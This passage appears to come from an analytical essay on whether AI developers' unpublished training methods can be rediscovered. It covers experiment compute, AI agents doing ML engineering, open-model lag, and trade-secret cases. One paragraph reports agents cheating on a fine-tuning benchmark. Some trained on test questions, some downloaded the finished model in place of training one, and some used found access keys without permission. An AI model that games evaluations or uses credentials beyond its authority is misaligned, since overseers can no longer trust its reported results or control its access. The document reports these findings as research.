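These shares show that experiments are a large input, but not that compute can replace the people who design them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found one attempt to estimate how well compute and researchers substitute for each other, with inconclusive results. They think a lack of "taste" in choosing experiments could be a bottleneck. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute teams get, or at least ask managers whether they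 would make more progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips. No company has published such results, but Meta's experience is some evidence that craft doesn't reduce to compute, since the company had ample compute for experiments and Llama 4 still disappointed.

Compute can replace some assets, but it can take a lot of it. The Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer to generate and filter training data for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this produced slightly more carbon emissions than all the final training runs combined. Generated data also can't supply expertise that the model generating it lacks.

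### How quickly methods improve

A follower could also skip the search and make up for inferior methods with a larger final run. Whether it can afford the extra compute depends on how fast the leaders' methods improve, and estimates differ widely. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used 231 models and found that the necessary compute halves about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the central figure as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. This means methods become about 2.7 times as efficient each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

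Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process, including the later stages. A follower whose methods are two years old needs about 12 times as much compute at the lower rate and 100 times as much at the higher. Many companies might be able to afford 12 times the compute, but 100 times could cost more than the search. The estimates are hard to reconcile because few developers have disclosed their training compute since 2024.

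These rates include published methods, so they overstate what secrecy is worth. Progress may also have been less steady than the rates imply. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, all the shared progress came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third.

The rate may also depend on the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. In small models, all the changes since 2012 that they could test or find estimates for made training less than 100 times more efficient in total.

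They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of a large model in 2023, their results give a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of text, both of which become more valuable with size.

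This is a long extrapolation, since none of the models in these experiments had more than 29 million weights. The 2024 paper looked for this kind of dependence on scale and found it negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main method that a given improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every size. But the experiments compare the two kinds of network directly, whereas the 2024 paper inferred the effect from published results for many different models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a small developer that learns a leader's method will gain less from it than the leader did.

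### The price of a search

Microsoft AI's report gives enough detail to roughly estimate how much compute rediscovery would take. The company tests changes on a series of increasingly large models, which it calls a "scaling ladder". Within an experiment, each model is trained on the same number of tokens per active weight, usually 100 to 200 for architecture tests. The team looks for gains that persist as the models grow, adds each successful change to the design, and measures the next change against the improved version.

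With r tokens per weight, a model with N active weights reads rN tokens, so its training takes

C = 6 × N × rN = 6rN²

Doubling the size of the model therefore quadruples the cost of testing it. The final pretraining run, with 34.7 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens, took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 100 tokens per weight, testing one change costs:

| Models in the test, by active weights | Operations | Share of the final pretraining run | Tests for the price of that run |
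|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 to 2.6 billion (four models) | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 0.09% | About 1,070 |
| 0.37 to 6.1 billion (six models) | 3.8 × 10²² | 0.6% | About 165 |
| 0.37 to 21.7 billion (seven models) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 5.1% | About 20 |

Microsoft used the first four sizes to decide where to place the model's experts. Suppose a report omits 20 such choices, each with four plausible options. Trying the three alternatives for each choice takes 60 tests, which together use about 6% as much compute as the final run. If craft consisted only of such choices, any company that could afford the final run could afford to rediscover them.

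This assumes that the choices don't affect each other. Testing every combination would take 4²⁰ experiments, or more than a trillion. Interactions are common. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate effects of several improvements and expected a 21.7-fold gain, but combining the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. Developers therefore retest choices as the design changes, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes. Three rounds of 60 tests would still use only about 17% as much compute as the final run, but the follower would also need to know which 20 choices to test. SmolLM3's engineers, for example, lost a trillion tokens of training because of a random seed, which nobody would have thought to list as a choice.

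Finding a data mixture takes much more compute. Microsoft's report doesn't give the number of tokens used to train each of its several thousand small models, so any total is a guess. If 3,000 models were spread evenly over the four sizes from 760 million to 4 billion active weights and trained on 100 tokens per weight, the search would take 1.8 times as much compute as the final pretraining run. With 20 tokens per weight, it would take about 0.4 times as much. If all 3,000 models were the smallest size and trained on 100 tokens per weight, it would take about 0.17 times as much.

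The two large runs on rival mixtures add another 0.9. On these assumptions, Microsoft used between about one and nearly three times as much compute to learn how to mix the data as it did for the final run. IBM is at the lower end of this range, since it used about as much compute to search for good settings for Granite as it did for the final pretraining run. These figures exclude reinforcement learning, where Olmo 3's developers used more than ten GPU-hours on development for every hour of the final runs.

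### When the answer changes with scale

Small tests can replace large ones only if they give the same results. In Microsoft's experience, the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute increases. Other changes show little benefit in small models but become valuable in large ones. A follower that tests only small models will therefore adopt changes whose benefits fade at scale and reject some that would have helped. The table shows how much compute it takes to guard against this. Adding a model with 21.7 billion active weights to the first four sizes multiplies the compute for each test by about 55, so 60 tests use about three times as much compute as the final run, up from 6%.

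Even a test on a large model may favor the wrong mixture if it is too short. Microsoft's two mixtures changed places in the ranking after about 10 trillion tokens of training. At 100 tokens per active weight, a test with the same 23 billion active weights would have stopped at 2.3 trillion tokens, with the wrong mixture still ahead. A test long enough to reveal the change takes over a fifth of the final run's compute for each candidate, and nobody knows in advance how long the test needs to be.

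The field once made a mistake of this kind. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more text. The rule gave too little weight to text, partly because their experiments were small. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally, which became known as the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules gave similar results at the scales tested in 2020 and diverged in larger models, so repeating the original small experiments would not have exposed the error.

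Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the best evidence that discovery can still take little compute. He estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow progress in algorithms dramatically. But his list leaves out ideas that failed, and the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. Meta and DeepSeek also had to find out which of these ideas still worked in their own large models.

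Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that limits on compute would make important improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use. The two findings are compatible if inventing an idea takes little compute but confirming it takes a lot. A leading developer confirms some ideas while training models it would have trained anyway. Followers learn from a published architecture that the design works at that size, without having to test it themselves. If the developer withholds the data mixture, they have to do large runs of their own or trust small ones.

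## Can AI assistants supply the missing know-how?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can write a program, run it and respond to the result. A company that could rent capable agents would have less need to hire people who have trained large models before. But those people do several kinds of work, and agents do some kinds much better than others. The work includes remembering advice scattered across papers and forums, writing and repairing training code, rebuilding methods from incomplete descriptions, running and interpreting ablations, and deciding what to test.

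### Public lore and broken code

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can fine-tune a small model by themselves. The agent gets a pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one H100 chip, internet access, and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings, so it has to find and apply public advice.

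In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short programs. Opus searched the web for a known dataset of coding exercises, wrote the training code and filtered out exercises that overlapped with the test. It then started a training run that would have taken almost fifteen hours, and used nearly six hours before the run timed out. It cut the data to a tenth, finished a shorter run and added a missing configuration file. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and using Opus cost $4.62. An experienced engineer would probably have timed a few steps before starting, but Opus found the data and fixed the faults without help.

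In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a much larger task. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them. For example, when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

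Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case on a far larger system, where a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, while the company thinks a person would have needed two or three days. Anthropic chose to publish this example, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude succeeds. A crash is also easier to notice than a silent fault like SmolLM3's.

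### Rebuilding a method from a description

Agents can usually repeat a study if they have its code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic. But published training recipes often come without the code or data.

PaperBench, a test from 2025, requires an agent to rebuild a study from scratch. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that a language model marks the result against a detailed rubric, which the test's developers wrote with the original researchers. The acknowledgements in *PaperBench* (2025) thank those researchers for clarifying their methods and sharing extra material, so even the rubric writers needed more than the published papers. The test's two standard agents improved little after the first hour. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities,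 cites PaperBench as a case where agents beat humans on small budgets and lose to them on large ones.

To measure how much a missing detail matters, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, varied what they told the agent. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. By May 2025, contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of 19 tasks, the agent started with the program behind one record and tried to match the next. The score is the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

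F = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

For example, if the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9.2, F would be 40%. The agent got either no hint or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the changed program), a plain-text description, and a short paper about the change. The ranges below cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

| Model | Pseudocode | Plain text | Short paper | All three |
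|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. For o3-mini, generally the best at using hints, pseudocode helped more than twice as much on average as a short paper, although developers usually publish papers. The other models don't show this pattern. Claude did best with the short paper, and Gemini did about equally well with the paper and the pseudocode.

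Even with all three hints describing the solution, the best agent recovered less than half of the improvement. On one task, adding documentation for an unfamiliar software component to the hints lowered o3-mini's score from 10% to 6%. Mistakes also accumulated when Zhao and colleagues made an agent reproduce each record starting from its own previous attempt. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. A follower rebuilding a whole recipe could run into the same problem.

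These models are from early 2025, so the percentages are well out of date. The value of detailed hints may have changed too, since a model that programs better can work from a vaguer description.

### From a working run to a good model

In newer PostTrainBench results from March 2026, four pretrained models averaged 23.2% on seven tests after the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, trained them further. They averaged 7.5% without this further training, and the versions their developers had fine-tuned averaged 51.1%. But the pretrained models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come simply from teaching the models what an answer should look like.

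*TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives scores for later agents that trained one of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Who did the fine-tuning | Competition mathematics | Creative writing | Calling software functions | School mathematics | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 46.0 | 64.0 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 30.3 |
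| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0 | 13.6 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 36.5 |
| Alibaba | 26.7 | 49.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the pretrained model and Alibaba's version. The best agent in March had closed 36%, though that figure is an average over all four models. Kimi K3 scored zero on the function-calling test, which suggests that one test can change the ranking a lot. In the March results, some agents' scores on the same test varied by 40 points or more between runs.

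The comparison also favours the agents because each run produces a model for a single test, while Alibaba's one model has to do well on all of them. Epoch AI nonetheless describes the average as a measure of broad competence in later training. Combining abilities without weakening any is a large part of a developer's work, as the merging of specialist models in K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 illustrates. On the other hand, the agents had ten GPU-hours, while official fine-tuning takes thousands.

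Agents sometimes cheat on this task. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions and others downloading the developer's finished model instead of training their own. Some also found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. A team that relies on an agent for expertise it lacks might not notice that a good score came from training on the test questions.

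Researchers are already improving on these agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that organise the work better, such as DataMaster, which keeps a shared record of the data it has tried. RSI-Dojo generates fine-tuning tasks for practice, which developers can use to train models to be better at training models.

### Running experiments and reading the results

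An ablation suits an AI agent well if the goal is a single number. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible. By the company's figures, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that the company can train its real models 52 times faster.

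Agents have much less room for improvement in a program that experts have already optimised. METR started six models from the NanoGPT record of March 2026, which was under 86 seconds, with a budget of about $10,000 for each. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, on each further 1% of speed. METR calculated each agent's *expenditure horizon*, which is what the same gain would have cost in human labour. The results ranged from zero to about $3,000, and the highest corresponds to an improvement of roughly 1%.

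The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the tests, because the models had only picked out lucky measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough to adopt. METR suggests that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and gets little from a larger budget once it has found them. That would explain why agents do well on small budgets and badly on large ones.

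Newer models go further in a related contest that allows changes only to the optimiser. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs with 18 models. Claude Fable 5's best result closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Kimi K3 52.2% and GPT-5.5 8.1%. The runs differed in length. Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after a day and needed most of nine days for the rest of its gain.

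These contests may overstate how well agents would do on unpublished problems, because past solutions are public and models may have seen them. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, recommends the optimiser contest as a training environment as well as a test, because beating a record is a convenient reward. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on the NanoGPT speedrun.

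Tests in the contests are also quick and cheap. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, while METR notes that a developer may need to spend millions of dollars on compute to learn whether a pretraining change works in a leading model.

### Choosing what to try

The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did the engineering well but the research poorly. The original authors scored the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

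The agents' first ideas were similar to the authors'. But the agents dropped the more ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented these weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than designing a better experiment. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

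Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the work they were marking. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, they gave specific reasons, and the agents agreed with many of them in their reviews. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Anthropic has tested the same kind of judgement on a smaller scale. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive path, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

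Agents do better when someone else has defined success. In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered about 23% of the performance lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

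The speedrun contests support the same conclusion. PulseAugur's *AI agents set new records in nanoGPT training speedrun*, an automated news summary, describes an earlier project in which Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and beat the human record. They did this mainly by tuning settings and recombining known methods, and they needed new human records to keep improving. The Decoder reports that contributors told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The public record lists the 82 changes that worked, so an agent that learns from it gets little help in avoiding the failures.

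How serious this weakness is depends on how much of a recipe comes from open-ended research. Anthropic argues that AI developers make most progress incrementally, by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Much of the unpublished part fits that description, including most hyperparameters and filter thresholds. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Somebody still has to choose the tests that an agent will optimise, and Microsoft AI keeps private the tests it uses to choose data.

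### How much developers have automated

Developers report rapid automation of their own work, mostly in figures that outsiders can't check. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It thinks the eightfold increase overstates the real gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

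In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude led under human supervision. The figure was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said that month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. In July OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI left this out of the 81-page document it published about the model.

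If agents speed up research and the research produces better agents, progress might accelerate without any extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this:

ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. ε₁ measures how the efficiency of existing algorithms affects the rate at which researchers improve them. It is usually below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. ε₂ measures the effect of AI capability on that rate, and ε₃ measures the effect of better algorithms on capability. For example, if ε₁ were 0.4, ε₂ 0.8 and ε₃ 0.5, then ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ would be 0.8 and the acceleration would fade.

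One estimate, based on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, is that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the feedback to be strong enough. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made it about 9% more productive. Over ten points, gains of 15% would make research about four times as productive, while gains of 9% would make it 2.4 times as productive. So the feedback still seems too weak, but it has been getting stronger.

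The 9% figure relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. In its commentary on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calculation very loose and says that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which growth becomes explosive within six years. The simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, so it is not a forecast from today's level of automation.

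### Who gains?

A small team can now get engineering skill cheaply from an AI agent. One PostTrainBench run costs up to about $30 for GPU time, plus the cost of the agent. All 28 combinations of model and test cost roughly $1,500 with Claude Opus 4.6. A student could afford to adapt a small open-weight model to one narrow task and might beat the official version on that task. One agent trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

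Agents are less help in building a leading model, because they don't remove the cost of experiments. In most of METR's runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the total cost. Microsoft's cheapest test of a design change, on four small models, would take one H100 about 200 days at a third of its full speed. A team that can't afford such a test will gain little from an agent that could interpret the result. An agent also can't produce a supplier's expert-written tasks or a company's records of conversations with users.

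AI assistants may most benefit companies that have plenty of chips but little experience, which was roughly Meta's position in 2025. An agent that finds faults in training code and runs hundreds of ablations could replace some of the engineers these companies would otherwise recruit. It would help less with the decisions Lambert describes, such as which changes to combine in a large run.

Withholding access to agents would only partly prevent this. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, almost matched Claude Opus 5 in Prime Intellect's contest, and its developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded. The software around a model also affects its performance. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% on PostTrainBench with OpenAI's agent software and under 8% with an open-source alternative.

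Leading developers still have several advantages. They can use their best models before anyone else. For example, Anthropic's charts of its engineers' output mark a period of "internal access" to Mythos Preview before its release. Leading developers can also run far more agents at once. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American laboratory will soon have the equivalent of tens of thousands of staff, and later hundreds of thousands, most of them agents.

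A leading developer could also train an agent on its private records of experiments, including the failures that papers leave out. That agent might be able to identify which changes stop helping at scale, which a rival's agent couldn't learn to do from public sources. Selling access would let customers benefit from some of this knowledge, so the developer would have a reason to keep the agent for its own staff.

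## How long do unpublished methods stay private, and how do they get out?

Nobody outside a company can tell when a rival learns one of its methods. The closest available measure is the lag between a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's service, and the first open-weight model that performs as well.

Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For a day t, the lag is

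L(t) = t − max{d : F(d) ≤ O(t)}

O(t) is the score of the best open-weight model available on day t, and F(d) is the best score any model had reached by an earlier day d. The average lag was four months, up from three for the period between January 2023 and October 2025. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the earlier best, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 just over five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was more than five months behind on this stricter test.

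The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares release dates instead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it matched open models with earlier closed models that did about equally well at hacking. The tests were 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates lags on the Artificial Analysis index.

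| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | AISI |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
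| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models in September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The true lags are probably longer. Developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, and leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that applied to Epoch AI's average of four months, the lag would be nearly eight months. But people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

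A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier but scored nine points below Claude Fable 5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

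### Why the lag is a loose guide to secrecy

Suppose a company discovers a method in January and releases a model that uses it in June. A rival works out the method in July, trains for three months and releases an equally good model in October. The lag between the models is four months, but the method stayed private for six, and the rival found it one month after the release. If the rival had matched the first model another way, such as by training on its answers, the method might still be private in October.

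Reasoning models are a useful case because their release dates are well known. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and said little about how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, so DeepSeek probably didn't catch up by using more compute. It is harder to say when DeepSeek understood the method, or how much of it DeepSeek had developed before o1 appeared.

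Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If the rumour is right, Anthropic had the method about five months before that release, so the gap between the two companies' releases is almost useless as a measure of how long the method stayed secret.

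Other advances took longer to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models needed more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks. Meta's Llama 3 405B was the first to reach it. Much of GPT-4's performance came from its scale, which a competitor had to pay for even if it knew the methods. Reasoning could be added to a model a developer had already pretrained, which may be why it spread faster.

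### Rediscovery and publication

A company that releases a model has already shown its rivals that the result is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others are willing to put much more effort into trying.

In one case from biology, researchers recovered most of an unpublished method's performance from a broad outline of its design. In late 2020, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately. Academic researchers knew roughly how it was designed, but not the exact architecture, the loss functions or the tricks used in training. Within seven months, a small team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team used roughly half as much compute. The ten-point gap gives some idea of how much the unpublished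 details contributed to accuracy.

DeepMind published its full method on the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper came out. The simplest way for a method to get out is for its owner to publish it, and publication can spread it further than any leak. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper gave its learning algorithm and reward rules to every other developer, including those with far more chips. Epoch AI points out that the large companies still read the academic literature, so a follower that publishes also helps the leaders. Developers still have work to do after reading about a method, though, as the DAPO team found with DeepSeek's algorithm.

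### Staff who change employer

People who change jobs can take knowledge that nobody has written down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, the contract terms that bar employees from joining a rival. An engineer can therefore leave one of these companies and start at another within days.

Researchers also move between richer and poorer developers in both directions. Epoch AI notes that some people left OpenAI for Mistral, and that many others leave universities for the large companies. Pay differences limit how much expertise researchers bring from the United States to China. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and about $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI guesses that this gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions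 stay there.

Acquiring unpublished methods by hiring takes longer than one might expect, because new staff have to work with a different employer's software, data and managers. Even Meta's costly recruiting took months to produce results.

Employees may take their general skills to a new job, but trade-secret law forbids them to take or use confidential information. To win a case, a company has to identify a particular secret and show that it took reasonable steps to protect that secret and that the defendant acquired or used it improperly. A defendant who discovered the same thing independently has a complete defence.

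xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard this can be. xAI claimed that OpenAI had hired its employees in order to get its secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in early 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, as opposed to the people it had hired, though the judge let xAI file a revised version. The ruling was about what xAI had alleged, and left open whether any secrets had reached OpenAI.

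Proving that a secret went into a model would be harder still. Suppose an engineer tells a new employer that code should make up half of the pretraining mixture. The finished model's weights don't record who suggested the figure, and the new employer may have run ablations that point to the same answer. The former employer would need the new employer's internal messages, code and training logs. It usually can't demand those until a judge has accepted its complaint, but it may struggle to write an acceptable complaint without them.

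### The Ding case

The law works better against someone who copies files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that the material covered the design of Google's own AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. So Ding took infrastructure know-how rather than a data mixture or a reward design.

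While still working at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. One of its documents said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said Ding had an intern scan Ding's identification card at Google's offices while Ding was in China.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after he began copying files. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August and upheld the rest. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this. His ruling,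 quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though Ding had kept copying files for almost a year.

In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

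American courts have little power over a foreign company that benefits from a theft, so the government has begun to use sanctions. It first applied a 2022 law on trade-secret theft in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools (National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to it. MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

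The case doesn't show how useful the files were. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, but designs for Google's custom chips are of little use to a company that can't get the chips made. Outsiders can also steal from leading developers, as the Mercor breach showed.

### Copying a rival's answers

A company can also learn from a closed model by paying to use it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

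| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers against rubrics, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

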